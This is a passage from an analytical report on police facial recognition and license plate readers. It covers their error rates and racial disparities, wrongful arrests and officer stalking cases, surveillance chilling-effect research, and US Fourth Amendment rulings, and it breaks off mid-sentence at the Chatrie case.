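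The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, and that a trained operator and an investigator must both check any match. The Home Office has also bought a new algorithm, which it says police can use at settings without significant differences between groups. Cognitec says later versions of its software are much less biased, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Human checks are only a partial safeguard. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Guardian, says police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

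Live facial recognition did better in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). With 18,000 people on the watchlist and a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software recognized 89% of the wanted volunteers who walked past. It gave a false alert for about one in 5,700 passes by other people. Differences between ethnic groups were not significant at that threshold, but they were at 50 and below.

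The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the system treats the groups alike, because there were so few errors to compare. Even with a watchlist ten times as long, only three volunteers triggered a false alert, of whom two were Black, one was Asian and none were White. London's street figures also contain too few false alerts to settle the question. At one error in 5,700 passes, researchers would need about 114,000 passes by members of one group to see 20 false alerts.

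The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software from many companies. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences between demographic groups remained in NIST's latest results. In those tests, the software checks whether two pictures show the same person, as a passport gate does, so the results do not directly measure the error rate when police search a large database.

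### Officers without the software

Defenders of the technology reply that officers are also biased without it. Brantingham and colleagues cite many studies that found racial disparities in traffic stops, street stops, drug arrests and the use of force. The Baltimore simulation suggests that ordinary hot spot maps create feedback loops too. Lum and Isaac accept that human analysts often used the same data and got the same unequal results, but they worry that software makes those results look scientific and a police chief harder to hold responsible for them.

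The reply is stronger for plate readers. An alert for a stolen car gives an officer a reason to stop that car whatever the driver looks like. If these stops replace stops based on hunches, officers may stop fewer innocent drivers, but they might instead make both kinds of stop. Camera placement also matters, because people driving stolen cars are more likely to be caught in neighborhoods with more cameras.

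People who work on racial bias in policing may still accept some of these tools. For *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) brought together 15 British police staff, 11 community representatives and four academics to assess 13 uses of AI. Every group that rated hot spot mapping or live facial recognition accepted it for specific purposes, with rigorous checks. All four groups that rated risk scores for individuals rejected them, mostly because they objected to the idea itself rather than to how police might carry it out. The participants came largely from the networks of a police program on race, so they do not represent the public.

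A better trial of forecasting would randomly assign whole police districts to use software trained on victim reports, use an analyst's map, or carry on as usual for at least a year. Each district's forecasts would use only its own records, so that a feedback loop could develop. Researchers would count stops and searches as well as arrests, and compare them by race with a local survey of crimes residents had suffered, including unreported ones. Without that survey, they could not tell whether heavier patrols reflected more crime or only more recorded crime.

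Police departments could test plate readers by introducing alerts in some patrol areas before others and recording the reason for every traffic stop. If officers act on alerts instead of hunches, they should make fewer discretionary stops in the areas with alerts and find a stolen car or a wanted person in a larger share of all stops there, among drivers of every race.

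## Records of error and misuse

Live facial recognition software can classify almost everyone correctly and still produce mostly false alerts, because so few of the people it scans are wanted. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, ten of them are wanted, and the software recognizes nine of the ten. The table shows the result at three rates of false alerts among the other 99,990 people.

| False alert rate | Wanted people flagged | Other people flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
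|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

At the highest false-alert rate, 0.1%, a seller could truthfully call the software 99.9% accurate, even though 11 of every 12 alerts would point to the wrong person. The share of wanted people in the crowd, known as the base rate, matters as much as the error rate. If 100 wanted people walked past and the software recognized 90 of them, 47% of alerts would be right at the same false-alert rate.

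The 2026 figures for London's street cameras work out at about 62 correct alerts per 100,000 faces scanned and one false alert per 270,000, so more than 99% of alerts are correct. The railway station trial also had a very low error rate per face scanned, but its only alert in the first months was false.

When police search stored photographs after a crime, the base rate is the chance that the culprit is in the collection. Suppose they run 100 searches, and the culprit's picture is there in 50. If the software ranks the right person first in 48 of those, and has no threshold to stop it from returning a candidate in the other 50, then 52 of the 100 top candidates are innocent. Many of them will look a lot like the culprit, because the software selects faces by resemblance.

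### Cars wrongly flagged as stolen

A camera may misread a plate, or match a correctly read plate to an outdated hot list. The best-known figures come from the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), which covers alerts from cameras inside police cars in August and September 2025. In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly, but further investigation found that the car was not stolen. Outdated lists probably explain these cases. Alerts led officers to 337 stolen cars over the same two months.

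Press accounts have misreported this finding. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* blames Flock for the 161 errors, but another company, Axon, supplied the cameras. Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?* repeats a claim that each alert ended with officers pulling over an innocent driver, and that the error rate was 32.3%, or 161 out of 498. The inspector general did not establish how many of the 161 cars the police stopped. The records give no useful outcome for most alerts. Of the 5,911 plates that triggered an alert, 4,575 are marked "no action taken," which the system also enters when an officer selects nothing.

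Roughly one in three police stops that follow an alert from a Flock license plate reader may be due to a data problem. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) found only one place that publishes regular reports of such errors, Oak Park, Illinois. In a typical reporting period there, police released the driver because of a data problem in a third or more of the stops that followed a Flock alert.

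Better cameras would not prevent errors caused by an outdated list of stolen cars. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, blames the FBI's national database, whose structure he calls archaic. Police departments share the blame, since they have to remove a car from the list after finding it.

Misreads are a bigger problem where stolen cars are rare. Suppose a million cars pass a town's cameras, which misread 5% of the plates, and one misread in 1,000 matches a plate on the hot list. That produces 50 false alerts. If 200 of the passing cars are stolen and the cameras catch 190, about 79% of alerts are right. If only 20 are stolen and the cameras catch 19, the share falls to 28%. In Roseville, California, Flock's cameras misread the plate in 71% of the 1,427 alerts they sent over two years.

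An officer can catch most misreads by comparing the photographed plate with the one on the list. Skipping that check is dangerous because police often treat the driver of a stolen car as a threat. In Los Angeles, 46 of the 68 stops in which an alert led to an arrest involved high-risk tactics, which usually means that officers call for backup and draw their guns. In Morristown, Tennessee, a camera read the letter O as a zero, and officers held two grandparents at gunpoint while their three-year-old granddaughter watched from the car. In Toledo, Ohio, a camera read a 7 as a 2, and officers set a dog on the innocent driver and jailed him for several hours.

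In a July 2026 review, the Institute for Justice identified 27 mistaken stops and arrests since 2018, and its list later grew to 36. Officers pointed guns at people in nearly two thirds of the original 27 cases. The share among all mistaken stops is probably much lower, because a stop that ends with an apology rarely makes the news.

Camera errors caused only about a third of the cases. In the others, officers entered the wrong information or misunderstood the system's output. After an attempted carjacking, San Diego police had no plate number for the red Alfa Romeo they were looking for, so they searched by the car's appearance. They found a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away at the time of the crime, and arrested all three people in it. One passenger spent nearly a month in jail.

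### Wrongful arrests after a face match

Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. According to Yu and Wessler of the ACLU, a bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition software and replied with Williams's name and photograph. The investigator told police in one county that software had identified her. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, who was already a suspect in the first county's case. That message did not mention software, but they could have asked the first county's police how she was identified.

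None of the detectives checked whether Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, could have been in Maryland. They compared the two pictures and thought they looked alike, but the likeness was weak evidence because the software had picked Williams for her resemblance to the suspect. Photo lineups that include a software match have the same flaw, because a witness will tend to choose the match if the other people pictured look less like the suspect. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such a lineup.

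Evidence unrelated to the face is a much better check on a facial recognition match. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. New Jersey police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

Counts of these arrests differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine in the United States as of March 2026, while Yu and Wessler name 14 people arrested between 2019 and 2025. Their list does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, who brings the total to at least 15. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him for check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black, which is consistent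 with the higher error rates some tests have found for Black faces.

The true total is probably higher, partly because cases can take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, but the ACLU did not add her to its list until 2026. People who plead guilty to a minor charge, or never learn that software flagged them, may not appear on any list.

Nobody knows how many facial recognition searches American police run, so the 15 cases do not give an error rate. Detroit police ran only about 100 searches in 2023, and in February of that year they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false match. One case is too few to estimate a rate, but it suggests that the risk per search is not tiny.

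Many departments have a rule that a match is only a lead. Osorio alleges in his complaint that Florence had this rule, but that the detective failed to verify his identity. In November 2026, a federal judge allowed the suit to proceed (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail on a North Dakota warrant, similarly alleges in her own suit that police treated a match as sufficient grounds for arrest without any other evidence (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026).

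### Officers who searched for their own reasons

In the cases so far, police were trying to solve a crime. But the Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorized purposes. Investigators and prosecutors say 26 of them spied on current or former partners, those partners' new partners, or women they wanted to meet. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the 50 cases.

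One of the 50, the police chief of a small town in Georgia, searched for the license plates of his former girlfriend and her daughter about 600 times. The former girlfriend paid mechanics to look for a tracking device on her car before he told her he was using Flock. He died before his trial.

In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an officer over 179 searches for a woman he was dating and her former partner. He entered "investigation" as the reason for every search, according to International Business Times UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*. In July 2026, prosecutors also charged a Milwaukee internal affairs detective who had been investigating a colleague's misuse of Flock. They allege that he ran 20 searches of his own, which City Journal reports he logged as "test" or "training." He later admitted to putting a GPS tracker on the victim's car.

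The 46 officers are a minimum, because most of Flock's 140,000 active users may never have had their searches checked. The ratio of about one in 3,000 users therefore assumes that everyone else has used the system properly. David Ulevitch, the a16z partner who co-wrote the firm's essay on crime, told the Post that the number was "infinitesimally small" and the issue "truly a nonissue."

What we can learn from known cases depends on how they were discovered. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* found that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the dozens of cases it examined. Most came to light because a victim complained, usually about stalking in general. Internal audits caught several officers in 2026, and reporters found others by looking for odd patterns in public search logs.

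All of these methods are more likely to catch officers who search constantly than those who search a few times. If a supervisor checks a random 1% of searches, an officer who looks up a former girlfriend 600 times is almost certain to have at least one of those searches checked, but an officer who does it five times has a 5% chance. The Marshall Project (2026) reports that an officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, faces a charge over five searches, and his case emerged because the woman complained. The typical officer who misuses searches is therefore probably less obsessive than the known cases suggest, and there are probably more such officers than have been found.

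The institute also keeps a broader database of plate reader misuse. It listed more than 140 incidents at its launch on August 12, 2026, according to the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026), and 170 two weeks later, according to Jarrett's *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (2026). These totals include mistaken stops, so they do not measure how many officers were dishonest. The Post's investigation had just prompted reporters and police chiefs to look for misuse, so the database's rapid growth does not show that misuse was rising at that pace.

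Georgia accounts for 57 of the 170 incidents, about ten times its share of the country's population. Its officers may misuse the cameras more, but the count may also be high because Georgia is Flock's home state and one of at least eight states where misusing a plate reader is a specific crime. In Idaho, which has no such law, the attorney general did not charge a sheriff who had repeatedly searched for his wife's car and said he was checking the system's reliability.

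### Immigration, abortion and protest

License plate data can also reach agencies that a town's residents never agreed to help. In 2025, a sample audit by the Illinois secretary of state found that federal immigration authorities were receiving Flock data in violation of state law, according to City Journal. The Journalist's Resource cites 404 Media's finding that state and local police had looked up Flock data for federal law enforcement more than 4,000 times. It also reports that University of Washington researchers identified eight agencies in Washington state that gave the Border Patrol access to their Flock networks during 2025.

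Flock said in January 2026 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has no direct access to its data unless the agency that controls the data deliberately allows it. That statement does not address searches that local officers run as a favor to ICE. The University of Washington researchers also reported that a Flock pilot program had given federal agencies access to local data without the local agencies' knowledge.

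Police themselves have trouble detecting these searches. In July 2025, Los Angeles police looked through their search records for the words "immigration" and "ICE" and found neither. The check could find only searches in which officers had typed one of those words, and it did not cover other branches of the Department of Homeland Security. The department also shares data with 15 other California agencies but does not regularly inspect their searches.

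Two cases involve abortion. According to Institute for Justice (2026), a Texas sheriff's deputy searched 83,000 cameras for a woman who had allegedly had a medication abortion, and did so at her abusive partner's request. In the Menasha case, according to a police affidavit, the officer wanted to know whether his girlfriend had gone to a clinic to end a pregnancy, and he labeled his searches "welfare" checks, so searching the log for "abortion" would not have found them.

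There is less evidence on protests. Common Dreams lists spying on protesters among the ways police have misused the cameras. A search connected with a protest can be legitimate, for example if someone was assaulted there, so the number of such searches alone would not show how many were improper.

### Drivers flagged by a forecast

The Border Patrol uses license plate readers to decide which drivers to suspect. Associated Press' *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (2025) describes an algorithm that flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. The agency hid some of its cameras in ordinary traffic equipment and had access to plate data from local police and private companies, according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025).

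404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* reports that Border Patrol units also analyze people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers without suspecting them of a specific crime. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project says teams in the regions around Spokane, Washington, and Laredo, Texas, looked for "indicators of potential smuggling and criminal activity."

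Police stopped one of those drivers, Kyle Olson, in Montana. The New Republic reports that they told him his license plate was obstructed and later charged him with driving under the influence. He learned about the financial analysis from a government document he received in the case. Drivers who receive only a warning may never discover why police chose them.

Because smuggling is rare, searching for suspicious travel or spending patterns can flag far more innocent drivers than smugglers. Suppose 100 of every million drivers are smuggling something, and a pattern fits half of them but only 1% of everyone else. It would flag 50 smugglers and about 10,000 other people, so about one flag in 200 would be right. An officer can check a face match by asking for identification and a plate match by looking at the plate. A suspicious travel or spending pattern is much harder to check without stopping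 the driver and searching the car.

### Who reads the logs

Flock responds to concerns about misuse mainly by pointing out that it keeps a record of every search. Investigators got evidence against the Georgia police chief from these logs, and a new Flock feature that scans searches for suspicious patterns led a department in Albany, Georgia, to fire five officers. Ulevitch argues that, without Flock, officers like these would have escaped punishment.

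A log entry is useful only if someone can compare the stated reason with a real case. In Joplin, Missouri, DeFlock Joplin, a group that campaigns against the cameras, obtained the police department's search logs and found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason, such as "suspicious" or "drugs." Fewer than 3% were linked to a criminal case, so an auditor could not match the rest to a case file. Those searches were not necessarily improper, since an officer following a suspicious car may not have a case number yet.

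Flock lets departments require a case number for searches, but they can leave that setting off. The Washington Post reports that about one agency in four had turned on the feature that scans for suspicious patterns. Even a careful audit can misidentify who ran a search. Prosecutors in Indianapolis allege that an officer tracked his ex-wife more than 1,000 times using a colleague's login.

Los Angeles has had repeated warnings. The California State Auditor examined its police and three other agencies in a 2020 review, and City Journal reports that none of the four had ever audited a user's search. By July 2026, the Los Angeles department's audit division had published one report on the system, in 2022. Technology staff check search terms every month, but these checks are not meant to identify misconduct, and staff keep no formal record of them. The inspector general found that misuse is much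 harder to spot because officers type case details into free-text boxes.

Becker's model of crime also applies to police officers. A log deters misuse only if officers expect someone to read it and act on what it shows, and many departments have given them little reason to expect that.

### Older police databases

Officers were looking up former partners long before plate readers became common. City Journal cites a 2016 Associated Press count of more than 325 cases over three years in which agencies fired, suspended or forced out staff for misusing confidential databases. That count is hard to compare with the Post's 50 because it covers databases that almost every officer could use, while plate readers have spread more recently.

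In 2013, Minnesota's legislative auditor looked beyond known cases of misuse and examined how people used the state's law enforcement database. More than half of its 11,000 users had made searches that suggested misuse but did not prove it. About 100 officers had looked up one former colleague's driver's license record, more than 400 times in all, and she collected over $1 million in settlements. Plate reader users may behave better, but the gap between one user in two and one in 3,000 shows how much the measured rate of misuse can depend on whether anyone examines the searches.

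Officers have long been tempted to misuse police records, and plate readers give them more dangerous information. An officer can find a woman's address in her driver's license record, but a former partner probably knows it already. With a plate reader, he can learn when she went to the supermarket or that she was near a clinic, and a shared network lets him track her in other states. If he adds her plate to a hot list, the system alerts him when she drives past a camera. In Florida, a sheriff's deputy put a young actress on such a list in a plate reader system called Guardian. According to a police report and video from his dashboard camera, he nearly caused a head-on crash while speeding to stop her.

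## Surveys and experiments on chilling effects

Few drivers will ever have an officer look up their car out of jealousy, but many more may hear of it, and some of them may change what they do. A chilling effect doesn't require misuse, since a man might skip a protest just because a camera covers the road to it.

Becker's formula for crime also fits this choice. A person goes to a meeting if

B > q × H

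where B is what the meeting is worth to them, q is the chance, as they see it, that someone will record their attendance and use it against them, and H is the harm that would follow. Suppose the meeting is worth $20 to a man who fears losing his job, which would cost him the equivalent of $50,000. He will stay at home if he puts the chance above one in 2,500. In the earlier example, a burglar who stood to gain $1,200 and faced a $15,000 punishment went ahead unless he put the chance above 8%. Lawful activities can therefore be much easier to deter than crimes, because each person gains so little from them. Much of the benefit of a well-attended meeting also goes to other people, and the man who stays away may not take that into account.

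According to an interview published by Inter Press Service, anonymity in a crowd makes each protester part of a group instead of an isolated dissenter, and live facial recognition removes that anonymity. Publicity that makes thieves aware of the cameras may also frighten protesters.

### Wikipedia traffic after the 2013 disclosures

People who stay away from a meeting don't file a complaint, so researchers have looked for other evidence of chilling effects. One approach is to compare what people did before and after surveillance suddenly became news. In June 2013, the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was monitoring the internet on a huge scale. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics from January 2012 to August 2014. The study concerns online monitoring, not street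 cameras.

Average views fell from about 2.78 million a month before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards, or by 19%. To allow for existing trends, Penney also fitted this equation:

Views = β₀ + β₁ × (month) + β₂ × (1 after June 2013, otherwise 0) + β₃ × (months since June 2013)

Here β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the monthly trend before the disclosures, β₂ is the sudden change in June and β₃ is the change in the trend. Views had been rising by about 41,000 a month. They dropped immediately by about 694,000, or 24%, and then declined by about 26,000 a month.

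Those estimates leave out the article on Hamas, which had about 72,000 views in an ordinary month but more than 900,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when there was war in Gaza. With that article included, the sudden drop was larger, at 34%, but the trend did not change significantly. The evidence for an immediate effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for a growing one.

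Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15% that June, which leaves roughly ten percentage points of the 24% drop unexplained. Penney then compared the 30 articles most likely to worry readers with articles about security agencies. After correcting for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the last, Penney found that traffic fell by 25% for the sensitive articles and 7% for the agency articles, but only the first drop was statistically significant. Traffic to articles about infrastructure, such as bridges, hardly changed.

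News, rather than fear, may explain part of the difference. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, two months before the disclosures, probably drew readers to articles about terrorism but not to articles about bridges. Some of the drop in June could therefore be interest returning to normal. The Hamas figures show how strongly news can affect this kind of traffic.

### Experiments on speaking and searching

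An experiment avoids this problem because it reminds a randomly chosen group of participants about surveillance. Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University showed people a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes and asked how likely they were to comment on, like or share it. According to Quartz, more than 250 people finished the survey, and 121 of them had seen a repeated warning that the NSA monitors people online.

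About two thirds of the participants thought government surveillance was justified. Among them, the warning made those who believed they held a minority opinion less willing to express it, while those who thought most people agreed with them were more willing to speak. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, participants who considered surveillance unjustified were less likely to speak out even among people who agreed with them. The groups were small, since only about 80 people can have both approved of surveillance and seen the warning. Stoycheff said that much more work was needed.

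*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which followed 827 Swiss internet users for six weeks. The researchers sent each person 19 prompts, each with a news story on a sensitive subject. Each story had a 70% chance of mentioning the tracking of people's data. For instance, one version of a prompt covered abortion bans in US states, and the other covered women who had deleted period-tracking apps because they feared that someone would use the data against them.

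The stories about tracking lowered people's comfort with sharing an opinion online by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that a person would agree to search for the topic and paste in a link fell by 13%, which would lower a 50% agreement rate to about 47%. The odds that people would answer a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against COVID, fell by 23%.

These effects are small, but the stories also raised participants' sense of being watched only slightly, from 3.69 to 3.77 out of five, perhaps because most of them already assumed that companies and governments were tracking them. The two versions of a story also differed in more than the mention of tracking, so those other differences could explain part of the effect.

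Women, older people and people with less education were less comfortable sharing opinions to begin with, but Festic and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the tracking stories affected them more than others. People who happened to receive more of these stories over the six weeks did not become clearly less comfortable overall, though one of the three measures, comfort with searching, was significantly lower. A cumulative effect would have been hard to detect because the number of stories varied little, with most people receiving about 13.

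Other studies have found no effect. Festic and colleagues' review includes an experiment with 500 Austrian students in which teaching them about data collection did not significantly change their behavior. It also includes a survey of 504 people in Hong Kong from around the time the national security law was introduced. The law had no direct effect on how much they expressed themselves on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but they responded by protecting their privacy, which was associated with more political activity. The most frightened people may have declined to answer a political survey.

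### Activists, worshippers and cameras in public places

Interviews can show what people do when they face more serious consequences. Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023), in *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, interviewed 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe. All of them worked to hold their governments to account, for example as journalists, opposition politicians or campaigners, and all knew or strongly suspected that the state had watched them.

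Most described censoring themselves. A Ugandan who had spoken bluntly on television until the station's owners became afraid said, "now I have to talk in parables." A Zimbabwean with a large following said that about a third of their tweets contained information from people too frightened to post it themselves. Others avoided anyone they thought the state was watching.

The damage to trust may matter more than the censorship. Activists suspected one another of informing, so some stopped organizing large demonstrations and worked only with a few close friends. A movement that admits only people its members already trust will struggle to grow. Several interviewees feared arrest or forced disappearance, which would make H in the formula very large, so the results are weak evidence of how strongly a plate reader affects people in Ohio. Murray and colleagues also deliberately studied informers,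 physical surveillance and digital monitoring together, so their interviews cannot isolate the effect of cameras.

Police officers in Britain filmed people at a camp protesting against fracking, a method of extracting gas. One person interviewed for research on cameras at these protests said that local people who felt strongly about the issue were too scared to get involved. Some landowners who had let protesters camp on their land withdrew their support after the police contacted them.

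A Brooklyn imam said that some worshippers prayed at home and cited the police camera outside the mosque as the reason, according to ASIS International. His account is secondhand, and the camera may have been only part of the reason, since people there believed they were under constant surveillance. Still, it is one of the few reports of a fixed street camera changing a specific lawful activity.

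A United Nations study from April 2026, *Pushed Into the Shadows*, collected testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 countries who had been targets of digital surveillance. Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds* reports that people in Chile and Brazil went indoors when they heard the authorities' drones, and that anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress increased in affected communities. Residents may have feared raids that accompanied the drones as much as the drones' cameras.

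All of these interview studies select people whom the state has watched, so they cannot show how common those people's experience is. They can also miss the people who were most affected. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026) draws on interviews with 13 opponents of an oil pipeline in Uganda, 11 of whom had been arrested or detained after protesting. Anyone too frightened to attend a protest could not have been among those 11.

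London may soon provide more direct evidence. On May 16, 2026, police used live facial recognition at an anti-immigration protest, their first use of it at any protest, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026). Two days earlier, the group predicted in *Response to the use of live facial recognition at protests* (2026) that this would put many people off expressing their views. Attendance at one march could not test that prediction, because nobody knows how many people would have come without the cameras. The Chinese study of facial recognition and unrest used the weather to avoid this problem.

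None of these studies measured whether plate readers keep people away from clinics or protests, and the results for online monitoring may not apply to plate readers. According to Festic and colleagues' review, searches on DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises more privacy, increased after the 2013 disclosures, so some people switched search engines instead of giving up their searches. A driver who wants to avoid a plate reader has fewer choices, especially in a town without buses.

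Surveillance could also discourage people from reporting crimes. Trust in the police affects reporting, so victims may call less often if a camera network makes the police seem less fair. The lost reports would offset some of the information that the cameras were meant to give detectives.

### What people say and how long effects last

People can overstate or understate how much tracking changes their behavior. In a survey of 1,202 Swiss internet users cited by Festic and colleagues, between 20% and 45% said they had held back from various online activities because of tracking. The later experiment found only small changes from one prompt to the next. Both results could be true if people hold back all the time and one more news story makes little difference, but some people may also exaggerate how careful they are.

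Penney's evidence suggests the opposite. People recruited online rated how likely they were to avoid the sensitive topics if the government was monitoring them. The average rating was 2.62 on a scale from one to five, slightly on the "unlikely" side, yet actual traffic to the articles dropped sharply.

Ordinary social pressure can also easily look like fear of surveillance. Pew Research Center surveyed 1,801 American adults about the Snowden disclosures. The Week's *Poll* reports that 86% were willing to discuss the subject in person, but only 42% of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about it. Some may have feared the government, but people were also less willing to post if they thought their friends disagreed with them.

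Studies disagree about how long the effects last. The sensitive articles Penney studied were still losing readers 14 months after the disclosures, but Google searches returned to normal within a few months, according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*. In the Swiss experiment, people felt more watched as the weeks passed. They also became more comfortable sharing opinions but less comfortable disclosing personal information. These trends are hard to interpret because the topics of the stories changed too.

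People may stop noticing a street camera after a few months, and any deterrent effect on thieves could fade too. A news report about an officer stalking someone could then revive the fear among people who have done nothing wrong, without making thieves more worried about arrest.

### Fear of crime and support for cameras

Fear of crime also keeps people at home. Someone who skips an evening meeting because of robberies along the way has lost much the same freedom as someone who skips it because of a camera. If cameras make the street safer, or just make people feel safer, they restore some of that freedom. This is one reason some residents of high-crime neighborhoods ask for cameras.

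How much freedom people gain from street cameras depends on which crimes the cameras prevent. The evidence that they reduce crime is stronger for vehicle crime than for violent crime, which is probably what people fear most when they go out at night.

The gains and losses may also affect different people. Suppose new cameras persuade 60 of a neighborhood's 600 most fearful residents to go out in the evening, and lead 60 of a mosque's 300 members to pray at home. The changes cancel out in the total, but the mosque loses a fifth of its congregation.

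Residents of the same city can disagree about this, and one person can want some kinds of surveillance but not others. Detroit's police added facial recognition to Project Green Light, their network of cameras at local businesses. Before a city council vote in September 2020, resident Tawana Petty objected that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while predominantly White cities were banning it. A shopkeeper might want a police camera at the door and still share Petty's objection to facial recognition.

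Petty also said she was "beyond exhausted." *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) takes this as a sign of what happens when residents object repeatedly and officials don't respond. People can withdraw from public life because they think speaking up is useless or because they are afraid, so low turnout at a hearing on cameras could reflect contentment, fear or fatigue.

A poll that asks only whether people support police cameras would miss most of this. The British panels that assessed uses of AI in policing accepted some and rejected others. In Stoycheff's experiment, even people who approved of surveillance became less willing to express an unpopular opinion when she reminded them of the surveillance.

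### Putting a price on missed meetings

A city can put a rough value on preventing car theft, because most thefts lead to a police report and many lead to an insurance claim. If cameras prevent 50 thefts a year and each would have cost the owner and insurer $10,000, the benefit is $500,000 a year. The number of thefts prevented is uncertain, but researchers can estimate it by comparing the city with others.

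Missed meetings are much harder to count. Suppose public meetings in a city attract 40 people on average, with a standard deviation of 12, and new cameras frighten away two people per meeting. Even with attendance figures for 200 meetings before the installation and 200 afterwards, the difference would be only about 1.7 times its standard error, too small to rule out chance. Most groups don't keep such figures, and nobody could identify who had stopped coming without the kind of attendance list those people feared.

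A city could learn more by installing cameras in random order on similar streets and paying an independent organization to count visits to libraries, clinics and places of worship without identifying anyone. Researchers could survey residents on all the streets about how often they went out after dark and what kept them at home, to detect fear of crime as well as fear of surveillance.

The city would then have an estimate of the visits lost or gained, but no market price for them. A single average price would also be misleading. A march of 10,000 people can go ahead without 500 of them, while a group of six may stop meeting if its organizer drops out. A patient who delays treatment may become seriously ill, and the hospital's accounts will include the cost but nothing that connects it to a camera.

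## What courts and legislatures allow

A court can limit surveillance without estimating the harm in dollars. In the United States, most challenges rely on the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant for a search, which requires convincing a judge that they have probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. If a police practice isn't a search, the amendment doesn't limit how often or why they use it. Under the Supreme Court's usual test, police conduct a search when they intrude on a person's expectation of privacy and society accepts that expectation as reasonable.

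In 1983 the Supreme Court held that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements from one place to another on public roads. Police departments that use license plate readers rely on that rule, while their opponents cite later cases about machines that record where everyone goes.

### From following one car to recording everyone

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a series of robberies had obtained a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The records covered 127 days and averaged 101 locations a day. The Supreme Court held that this was a search because people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements."

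Cost was part of the Supreme Court's reasoning. Before digital records, police could follow a suspect for months but rarely did because of the expense, and people could count on that. Phone records made the same tracking easy and cheap. The low price that advocates see as the main attraction of surveillance technology is therefore one reason for courts to restrict it. But Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, who reviewed these cases in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), points out that the Supreme Court was concerned about retrospective tracking rather than efficiency as such. Because phone companies log everyone's location, police can look back at the movements of people they had no reason to suspect at the time.

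In 2021, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland and nearby states, applied *Carpenter* to surveillance of a whole city. Baltimore's police had hired a company to fly planes that photographed about 90% of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day. The company kept the images for 45 days. People appeared only as blurred dots, but officers could use other information to identify a dot and then trace that person's movements. A narrow majority held that looking at the images without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment.

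Baltimore had already ended the flights because of what the Fourth Circuit called "mixed results," so the city gave up little by losing the case. The judges therefore did not have to weigh a large proven benefit against the loss of privacy. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson argued in dissent that courts should leave cities more room to experiment.

### Phone locations and the Chatrie decision

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and video suggested that he had been talking on a cell phone, but police could not identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on every phone in a given area at a given time. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes how it worked:

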